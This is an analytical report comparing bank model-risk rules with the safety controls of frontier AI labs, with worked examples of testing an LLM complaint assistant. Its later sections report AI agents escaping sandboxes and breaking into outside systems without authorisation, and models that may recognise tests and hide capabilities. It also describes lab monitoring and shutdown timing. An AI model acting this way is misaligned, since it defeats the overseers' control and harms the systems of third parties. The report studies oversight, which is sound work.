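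Records that don't prevent a failure can still make it easier to correct. JPMorgan's task force could trace the faulty formula and the broken promise to automate because staff had left records. Researchers could find the bias in Germany by comparing banks' estimates with later defaults because banks had to report those estimates to the central bank. Power had also softened his view by 2019, arguing that accounting for a value such as safety can make it visible and practical in an organisation that would otherwise neglect it, and that this benefit has to be weighed against the distortions.

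Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They thought people who publicly commit to a rule may work harder behind the scenes to make it succeed. A manager who has told the board that every AI system gets an independent review has some reason to make sure those reviews happen.

There is also good evidence that inspections change what banks do. In a 2023 paper, Diana Bonfim and colleagues studied a series of on-site inspections in Portugal, where inspectors searched banks' loans for borrowers who were unlikely to repay. Banks sometimes keep lending to such "zombie" companies to avoid admitting a loss. After an inspection, a bank was up to nine percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie company, a drop of about half from the usual rate.

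Two American studies support the same conclusion. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared banks of similar size, using the fact that the Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest few banks in each of its districts. Banks among the largest in their district held safer loans and had steadier earnings than those that weren't, without growing more slowly. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a federal supervisory office that moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost many of its examiners. Savings institutions in that region then took more risks than similar institutions elsewhere, and more of them failed.

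These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that supervision is only a ritual. But the three studies are about lending, which examiners have judged for generations, and none measured AI controls. Inspectors in Portugal examined the loans themselves, so that study is strongest as evidence for inspections that go beyond policies and reports.

### Testing results as well as files

If the paperwork view is right, new AI rules will mostly produce more policies, inventories and committees unless someone also tests what the systems do. Based on their review of AI practitioners, Deng and colleagues similarly urge regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. Removing requirements won't achieve that by itself. The looser 2026 guidance may reduce banks' paperwork, but a bank that tested its models badly before can continue to do so.

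Testing a customer assistant from outside can be quicker than testing a credit model, because an examiner doesn't have to wait for loans to default. Suppose a bank's validation report gives an error rate of 1% for questions about fees. An examiner could ask the assistant 200 such questions and compare its answers with the bank's price list. At the reported rate, about two answers should be wrong. Sixteen wrong answers would be extremely unlikely by chance, so the examiner would learn that the reported rate is probably too low. The method only covers questions that the examiner thinks to ask, and a bank that knew them in advance could prepare its assistant for them.

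A firm's own reviews are harder to judge. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which they consider more informative than counting the systems stopped. They also want the challenge recorded before the decision, because a firm can log an objection afterwards to show that it listened. If banks held far more validation reports than retailers but changed no more of their AI systems before launch, the paperwork view would look right. Even this count can mislead, because developers who expect a tough review may fix faults before they submit the system.

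A bank's senior managers could avoid that problem by having someone put a known error, such as JPMorgan's faulty formula, into a test copy of a model and send the copy through the normal review without warning the validators. They would then see whether the validators find the error, and whether anyone stops the model when its sponsors press for approval.

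## Whether bank model rules fit general-purpose models

Banks developed validation for models that produce a number, and US regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance. An examiner can check an AI assistant's answers about fees against a price list, but its replies to complaints are harder to check. A customer may write about a blocked card, a missed rent payment and a rude employee, and two good replies could have almost no sentences in common. Applying the old validation steps to a particular system is one way to find out whether they still work.

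Suppose a large bank wants an assistant to answer roughly a million complaints a year. It pays a frontier lab for access to a language model that runs on the lab's computers. The bank adds written instructions, a tool that searches its policies, and a filter that blocks unsuitable replies.

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by seven Wells Fargo employees, goes through the main parts of validation under the 2011 guidance and adds tests for generative AI to each. The tests don't depend on that guidance remaining in force. The paper presents its authors' own views and reports no results from a working system, so it is better evidence of what experienced validators would try than of how well it would work.

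### Defined use

A credit model accepts only the inputs its developers chose, such as income and repayment history, but customers can type anything into a complaint assistant, including requests for legal advice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose restricting the assistant to its approved task and keeping records of conversations to detect misuse. The requirement to define a model's use still applies, but the bank needs technical controls to enforce the definition.

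The definition has to cover the assistant as well as the language model behind it. If the bank also uses the same model to draft credit memos, its inventory needs two entries with different limits and tests, because a good record of handling complaints is little evidence that the model will draft credit memos well. The inventory also needs to note that both uses depend on one supplier.

The bank also has to decide what the assistant must never do. It might prohibit promises of compensation above a certain amount, or any reply that discourages a customer from going to a regulator. Some complaints have legal consequences that the customer doesn't mention. For example, a message about a payment the customer didn't authorize can start a deadline for the bank to investigate. Validators need these cases in writing because they will use them as test questions.

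### Conceptual soundness and vendor access

Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design and data. This step mostly fails for the language model underlying the complaint assistant. That model has billions of internal settings, which the lab adjusted using an enormous collection of text that the bank has never seen. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of that data.

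They would instead have validators review published research on the model, then examine the parts the bank controls, including the instructions, the settings, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and the quality of any examples the bank used for further training. Validators would also compare the system with simpler ones. A program that chooses from 300 replies written by staff can't invent a refund policy, so if it handles most complaints equally well, the bank needs a good reason to use a language model for them.

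Validators can only partly explain the model's behaviour. They can trace each factual statement in a reply to the policy passage that supports it, which helps to explain that reply, but they can't use this to predict how the assistant will treat complaints in general. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider the general problem much harder and suggest that it may require a new idea of what counts as an explanation.

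The vendor's evidence, which banks rely on for other models they buy, is also less useful for a general-purpose model. A company that sells credit scores can show how they performed on loans, but a frontier lab sells one model for thousands of purposes and has probably never tested it on this bank's customer complaints. The lab may publish high scores on public tests, but the bank can't tell whether the questions were in the model's training data.

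Contracts can give the bank notice of changes and some audit rights. But even full access to the training data would be of limited use, because the bank's validators could read only a tiny part of it.

### Outcomes analysis

Validators can check a credit model's predictions against whether borrowers default within a year. A complaint reply written by a general-purpose model has no equivalent outcome. It may be accurate but leave out the customer's right to appeal, or be complete but insulting, so validators have to score several qualities separately.

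Bhattacharyya and colleagues would test an assistant that looks up documents by checking whether the passages it found were relevant, whether they support the reply, and whether the reply answers the customer's question. Scoring these separately helps the bank find the fault. If the assistant found the wrong policy, the bank needs to fix the search tool. If it found the right policy and misstated it, the problem is in the language model or its instructions.

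People can score a few hundred replies this way, but hundreds of thousands would be very expensive. Validators may use a second language model as a judge, and then have people check a sample of its decisions. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 replies as bad. The human check shows that it catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The true share of bad replies is then about:

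(5% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) ≈ 3.8%

That is about 385 bad replies, of which the judge flagged 308. Its other 192 flags were false alarms. A bank that reported the judge's 5% figure unchecked would overstate the share of bad replies and also miss 77 of them.

Validators can also check for invented facts, which AI developers call hallucinations. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This can't catch an error the model makes every time, such as always saying refunds take five days when the bank's policy is ten. Comparing each reply with the policy would catch this error, as long as the policy document is up to date.

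An assistant can perform well on average and still serve one group of customers badly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest grouping messages by meaning and measuring performance in each group. Suppose 95% of all replies are good, but only 70% of replies about a dead relative's account are. If 2% of the million complaints are about such accounts, 6,000 grieving customers a year will get a poor reply.

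The bank eventually learns about some outcomes, because some customers reopen their complaints or take them to a regulator. This resembles back-testing a credit model, but the record is incomplete because a customer who believes a wrongful refusal was correct may never come back. Outcomes analysis still works for a complaint assistant, but it needs major changes and produces several uncertain scores instead of one default rate.

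### Asking the same question many times

A credit model normally gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model may give different answers to the same question, so a single test can mislead. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at a Spanish bank and a Spanish insurer, propose using this variation to describe the model (*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, 2026).

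A tester can send a model the same prompt many times, starting a new session each time, then group the replies that mean the same thing and calculate each group's share. The tester then rewrites the prompt and measures how much the shares change. Some rewrites only reword the question, while others add details about the user or describe an extreme situation. The test requires only the model's replies, so a bank can run it without the lab's help.

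One experiment used a prompt about a borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt said that debt payments between 30% and 50% of income meant medium risk, and anything higher meant high risk. The borrower's payments were 40% of income, so the correct answer was medium. The experiment ran five versions of the question 100 times each, at three settings for randomness, on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, low-cost models.

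The model sometimes answered "high", and how often depended strongly on the wording of its instructions. Asking it to review its calculation didn't reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. A stronger model might make few mistakes on such a simple task, so the error rates matter less than how much they varied between similar instructions. A bank that rewrites its assistant's instructions should therefore repeat its tests.

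The scoring method also changed the results. When the prompt asked for an explanation, some replies began with the wrong category and corrected it further down. These replies were wrong if only the first answer counted, though every reply to that prompt was right when read to the end. A bank employee might read the whole reply, but software that takes only the first line would act on the wrong answer.

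A second experiment shows how to measure a control. Asked for the best music album ever, the same model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% to 90% of runs, depending on the randomness setting. When the prompt added that the user disliked the album, its share fell to between 0% and 4%. At the middle setting it fell from 88% to 4%, so the added sentence removed about 95% of the unwanted answers:

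1 − (4% ÷ 88%) ≈ 95%

Adding that the album was overrated was much less effective, and the album was still the most common answer. A bank could test its filter or a new instruction the same way, measuring forbidden promises instead of answers that name the album.

The model's favourite album also changed with the user's age when the prompt gave it, switching somewhere between 60 and 70. That is harmless in music, but a bank could send its assistant complaints that differ only in the customer's age and see whether it offers different compensation. Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution that such a difference doesn't by itself prove discrimination, because a characteristic such as age may be relevant to the task.

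### Monitoring a model that its provider changes

A bank's credit model stays the same until the bank changes it, but the complaint assistant may change because the lab has replaced the language model behind it. Even if the bank can keep a dated version for a while, it eventually has to switch to another. If validating a language model took the 12 to 24 months that the OCC once estimated for a new credit model, the bank might finish shortly before the lab withdrew it.

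The bank can respond by keeping a fixed set of test complaints and rerunning them for every new version. Suppose it sends one standard complaint 100 times. The old version offered a refund in 60 replies, referred the customer to an employee in 30 and refused in 10. The new version produces 45, 30 and 25. One of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's measures adds up the changes, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

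½ × (0.15 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.15

Zero means no change, and one means that the two versions had no kind of reply in common. Two samples of 100 from an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.07, so 0.15 deserves investigation. The figure doesn't show which version is better, so somebody has to read the replies. The new version may be refusing valid claims, or the old one may have been paying invalid ones.

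Of the steps in bank model rules, monitoring carries over best to general-purpose models, although it has to happen more often. The bank also has to watch for changes in what customers ask. If a new scam produces thousands of complaints unlike any in the test set, the assistant's past scores will be a poor guide to how it handles them.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose validators test the assistant on 3,000 complaints and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from:

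(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

The validators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't rule out 1,000 failures in a year with a million conversations. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

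To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the bank would need about three million tests without a failure, or three years' worth of its complaints. If people took two minutes to score each reply, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years for one full-time employee. The automated judge described earlier would wrongly flag 60,000 good replies for people to check and still miss a fifth of the bad ones.

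It is also hard to make the tests independent. If validators write 300 complaints and reword each one ten times, they have 3,000 tests, but the rewordings of each complaint may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests count as only 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1 in 100. Garcia-Lorite and Merino add that a bank using a lab's model over the internet can't verify that repeated runs are independent.

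Validators can do better by concentrating their tests on dangerous cases. For example, a customer who has left a violent partner might complain that he can still see her account. The worst reply would reveal her new address to him. If such cases make up 1% of complaints, 3,000 tests of these cases without a disclosure would put the upper bound at about 10 disclosures per million complaints. But this only helps with dangers that someone has thought of.

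A sample of ordinary complaints can't measure the risk from attackers either. A trick that works on one message in ten million may never appear in testing, but a criminal who finds it can use it every day.

How much these limits matter depends on the harm a failure causes. If 1,000 wrong answers cost $50 each, the bank may accept the $50,000 total. But it can't accept 1,000 disclosures of a hidden address, and testing won't rule them out with enough confidence. It's safer to give the assistant no access to addresses, so that it has none to disclose.

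A bank could also have an employee approve every reply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list this kind of review, done by staff with relevant expertise, among their controls. At one minute each, a million replies a year would take eight or nine full-time employees, which a large bank can afford. But if 1 reply in 1,000 is seriously wrong, each employee would see a serious error only about once every two days, and people who approve hundreds of good replies in a row tend to stop reading closely.

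### The dispute over excluding generative AI

These difficulties partly support the regulators' decision to exclude generative and agentic AI. If they had recommended particular tests in April, some might already be out of date. The 2011 guidance had also shown how easily banks and examiners can turn a recommendation into a requirement.

Critics accept that the technology is changing quickly but draw different conclusions. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators believe rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks still have to confront the risks. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely. State attorneys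 general have gone further. They want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, as Pape (2026) reported in September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

Rapid change is a good argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against general principles. Whichever model it buys, a bank can define how its assistant will be used, have independent people test it and monitor the results. The regulators could have kept these parts for generative AI and left out those that a bank can't carry out, such as reviewing the developer's data. But a bank that followed the familiar steps might have treated 3,000 clean tests as proof of safety, and a validation report that did so could do more harm than no report.

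As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued their promised request for information on banks' use of AI. Examiners have been collecting some of the same information privately. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that they were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Agencies normally publish the responses to a public request, so the delay mostly affects outsiders who want to know what banks are doing.

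### The state examiners' questions

State regulators moved first to fill the gap. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their national association, released a resource to help examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed non-bank financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The association published questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The resource also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

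State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these are far below the $30 billion in assets at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant, so the questions could reach many banks that the guidance largely leaves out. They could also reach mortgage companies and other lenders that the bank guidance has never covered. If those lenders now start validating their language models, that will lend some support to the examiner view, because their supervision will have changed much more than their losses or customers.

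*State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling firms more clearly how they were expected to document its use. The effect of this supervision will depend on whether examiners also ask for test results and try the system themselves.

### The OCC's November framework

On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to what federal agencies previously called artificial intelligence. The Trump administration told them to use "super intelligence" instead, and a footnote explains the term. According to another footnote, the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the 2026 guidance leaves out.

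The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. They include defined use, human review, cybersecurity, suppliers and internal audit. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, if an assistant's mistakes lead a bank to treat customers unlawfully, examiners should count that among the bank's compliance risks.

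The OCC's most useful idea is to rate a system by the consequences of failure, its freedom to act and the amount of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same reasoning, the same complaint assistant would be least risky if it drafts replies for employees to approve, riskier if it answers customers directly, and riskier still if it can also pay refunds. A $500 limit on each refund would cap the direct cost of 1,000 wrong payments at $500,000, which the bank can work out without knowing anything about the model's training.

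This approach suits the testing problem because a bank can often limit the damage from a failure that it can't rule out. The framework also covers more kinds of harm than the 2026 guidance, since its suggested factors include the effect on customers. But it relies on banks to classify their own systems honestly, and the OCC has already found large banks that put AI models in low-risk categories. Ignoring sophistication could also be a mistake for AI agents, because a more capable agent may be better at getting around its restrictions.

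The OCC treats the older model-risk principles as a source of ideas for generative AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the possible consequences, the speed of change, the variation in answers and its reliance on outside suppliers. Letting banks decide how often to check makes sense when the supplier changes the model every few months, but letting them decide how independent the checks should be is harder to justify, because a language model's developers are as likely as a credit model's to overlook their own mistakes.

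The components also distinguish between a person who approves each action in advance and one who watches the system and can intervene. The second person needs the authority and the practical ability to stop the system, which is close to the idea of effective challenge. Monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm.

The framework mostly uses the verb "may", and Morrison Foerster, a law firm, concludes that it sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Banks may still treat it as more than a suggestion. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that they typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding.

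The document also weakens the argument that the technology changes too fast for regulators to write anything useful. The OCC expects to update the document regularly, and could have done the same with guidance for banks. But a list of considerations for examiners is much easier to revise than a standard that thousands of banks have built procedures around, so the regulators' reluctance to issue such a standard is still understandable.

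### What transfers to the user and the developer

Some steps that a bank can't carry out are possible for the lab, and the reverse is also true:

| Practice | Bank that uses the model | Lab that builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Transfers, if technical controls enforce it | Mostly fails, because customers choose the uses |
| Conceptual soundness | Transfers only for the parts the bank adds | Transfers in part, because the lab can examine its data and training methods |
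| Outcomes analysis | Transfers with new scoring methods | Transfers for chosen abilities and harms, but not for every use |
| Monitoring and control of changes | Transfers, with new tests for each version | Transfers, and the lab decides when the model changes |
| Vendor evidence | Limited to contracts, published results and outside testing | Transfers as a duty to supply the evidence |
| Effective challenge | Transfers | Transfers |

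Effective challenge transfers most easily to general-purpose models because it depends more on people and their authority than on the type of model, and a lab's reviewers need the same standing as a bank's.

A lab can also run far more tests than a bank, perhaps three million, because it owns the model and can automate much of the work. But its customers use the model far more than a bank's customers use its assistant, and a failure rate of 1 in a million would still mean 1,000 failures across a billion conversations. The lab also can't remove every dangerous ability as easily as a bank can disconnect its assistant from customers' addresses, because the knowledge that helps a biology student may help someone who wants to cause an outbreak.

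The bank rules' measure of harm doesn't transfer to a lab, because the rules focus mainly on losses to the bank. For the worst risks, a lab also can't learn from outcomes the way a bank does. A bank can count the defaults a year after lending and correct its model, because it can survive the bad loans. A lab can't wait to see whether someone uses its model to help make a biological weapon. It has to test beforehand, under controlled conditions, whether the model could help, and then judge how well those conditions represent what a determined person could do with it.

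## How frontier labs' controls compare with a bank's

A lab could give its reviewers as much standing as a bank's validators have, but outsiders can't easily tell whether any lab does. Most of the evidence comes from *frontier safety frameworks*, the policies labs publish on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons. The labs' accounts of their own incidents help show whether they follow these policies.

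The table compares a large US bank's controls with their nearest equivalents at a lab. Most of the lab examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks are the most detailed, so a typical lab probably has less than the table shows.

| Function | Large US bank | Nearest equivalent at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and tiering | A list of models, ranked by importance | Capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards |
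| Independent validation | Tests by staff who didn't build the model | The lab's own safety tests, with some outside testing |
| Chief risk officer | An executive who challenges the business units | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves launches |
| Internal audit | A department that reports to the board | Rare, though Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check of its procedures |
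| Board committee | A risk committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Examiner access | Officials who can see records and demand changes | Invited assessors who can't demand changes |
| Incident reporting | A duty to tell regulators quickly | Largely voluntary disclosure, with some recent legal duties |
| Capital held against loss | A required minimum that rises with risk | No requirement |

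### Listing and testing models

Banks rank models largely by how they use them, while labs rank them by capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI put a model, Astra, in the Critical tier for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

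Labs, like banks, need to keep track of models that are still in development. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to the news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended its monitoring.

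In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, much as a bank's model needs validation before first use. The review before internal deployment matters because employees then use the model for real work, and it can access the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

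OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also argues that companies should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk. A safety case resembles a validation report, but the developer writes it, so it still needs an independent reader who can reject it.

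### Who can object inside the lab

Federal Reserve rules require large banking groups to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing the policy, checking that it has enough resources and receiving reports of possible breaches. The officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. A bank would normally separate oversight from approval, because someone who has approved a launch is badly placed to criticise it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report breaches to another executive, and by including a board member when the complaint is about the officer.

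At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them. This arrangement is closer to a bank's because advisers and decision-makers have separate roles, but the advisers can't stop a launch themselves.

Internal audit is harder to find. Anthropic reviews its own compliance, and about once a year it commissions outsiders to check whether it followed its main procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A bank's internal auditors don't repeat the validators' tests either, but validators and examiners also look at the bank's models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, but it has promised a full outside review only in limited cases. One is when a report covers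 a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Another is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, asks for a review.

### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for moderately good treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment, with less credit for saying "we may" than "we will".

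The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use among its peers for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

On governance, the part most like a bank's arrangements, the median score was 20% and the combined best was 75%. The median for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic scored above 25%. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored highly for a board risk committee. Most companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, but they tended not to describe who could independently challenge that decision.

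The gap between the median and the combined best was much smaller for analysing risk, at 17% against 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that labs could borrow governance practices from older industries but may have to invent ways to measure the risks of frontier AI. If they are right, the technology's novelty is a better excuse for vague risk thresholds than for a lack of internal auditors.

These scores measure documents, and practice could be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process would work well. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. This is an obvious conflict of interest, and it suggests that a company can score well by writing down what the assessors look for. Rankings also depend on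 what the assessor counts. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Nobody has scored a bank on the same criteria, so the labs' median of 18% doesn't show how their controls compare with a bank's. A bank publishes little about how it validates models, so its public documents might also score badly. The important difference is that an examiner can read the bank's internal documents.

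### What the labs have changed since

Some frameworks had weakened before the study was finished. In February 2025 xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders access to unredacted documents. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The scores reflect these changes but not what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

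Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe.

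The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also strengthens reporting duties. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Outside reviewers can publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information, a commitment Stelling and colleagues had not found in any framework. So the new version would probably score higher on transparency and lower on pausing.

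In banking terms, Anthropic replaced a fixed risk limit with a duty to explain how much risk it takes. JPMorgan's managers raised a limit after the bank had breached it, while Anthropic changed its policy before the situation it feared arose, and published its reasons. But in both cases, the organisation bound by the limit could also change it.

OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach, but the company said in August that it would revise that framework.

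OpenAI's actions are more informative than these documents because the company has stopped work several times. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

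OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent in a training exercise used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert had that priority, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

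A job at OpenAI now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This improvement is more relevant than OpenAI's new ability to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, because most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

OpenAI has therefore used its power to stop work, but it isn't clear from its announcements whether reviewers ever stopped work that senior managers wanted to continue, which is the purpose of effective challenge.

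### Access, incidents and capital

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. As a first step, OpenAI announced in November that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes much narrower access than OpenAI had promised. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, only two of the organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

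OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Outside researchers have also reviewed some of the labs' monitoring of their own models.

A bank can't choose its examiner or decide which employees the examiner may question, and it has to respond to what the examiner finds. Examiners with this access can still miss problems, as the OCC did at JPMorgan in 2012. The labs' assessors may have some advantages, since they specialise in AI and can work directly with models and training processes, whereas bank examiners mostly read documents. But a lab can end a voluntary arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision also began by agreement among banks and became binding later, so the labs' current programmes could be an early version of stronger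 supervision.

US banks generally have to tell their main federal regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of recognising it. OpenAI says it investigates any failure of its safeguards, even if it caused no harm, and discloses it to outsiders where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group makes the decision when people disagree. A bank's duty to report doesn't depend on whether the bank thinks disclosure is appropriate. Both arrangements depend on someone recognising the problem, though. OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

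Frontier labs have no equivalent of a bank's capital requirement. A bank that lends $100 million to ordinary companies typically has to fund at least $8 million of that with capital, most of it shareholders' money. If $5 million of the loans go bad, shareholders bear the loss and depositors are safe. Riskier loans can require more capital, so the bank pays something for taking risk even in years when nothing goes wrong.

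A bank that takes more risk is supposed to hold more capital, but a lab that trains a more dangerous model doesn't have to set anything aside. The lab can even save money by monitoring less. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, so a lab that spends $100 million running its models in research would spend about $20 million more to monitor all of it. A capital rule for labs would require an estimate of losses that nobody has yet experienced.

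### The case that the comparison misleads

The strongest objections to comparing labs with banks concern what labs do, whom they could harm and who can stop them. A bank that rejects a model can usually keep using the old one, while a lab that rejects its newest model gives up a product it spent years building. Lab managers therefore have more reason to overrule a reviewer. But a lab that finds a fault can retrain the model or add safeguards, and it employs people who understand the technology. A lab is therefore more likely than a firm that only buys models to have technical controls, but less likely to let an independent reviewer stop a launch.

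The worst harms from a frontier model would fall mostly on people outside the lab. When a large bank fails, part of the harm also falls on outsiders, including depositors, borrowers and taxpayers, and governments responded with examiners and capital rules. Such harm to outsiders is a reason to want similar controls at labs, but it also makes labs less likely to adopt them voluntarily.

Labs have a stronger motive to prevent failures that would hurt them first, so they have more selfish reason to contain their models than to stop strangers from misusing them. In July, OpenAI's models broke into some of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The SaferAI scores fit this idea. The best score was 74% for measures that secure a model and 40% for measures against misuse after release. Stelling and colleagues suggest instead that labs do better on security because they can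 borrow well-established practices from cybersecurity.

A bank can compare its forecasts with decades of defaults, but no lab has a record of AI catastrophes. Near misses are a partial substitute. After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases, or about one in 35,000, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A lab can track such a rate to see whether new safeguards reduce it, but can't use it to calculate the chance of a disaster, because the events that would lead to one may be quite different from the near misses.

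An advanced AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do. Bank regulators never had to deal with this problem, because a credit model gives the same score whether or not a validator is watching. More independent testers won't solve it if they all use tests the model can recognise. They would need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in ordinary use and measurements of its internal activity. A lab is in a better position than any outsider to collect that evidence, which is another reason to inspect what happens inside the lab.

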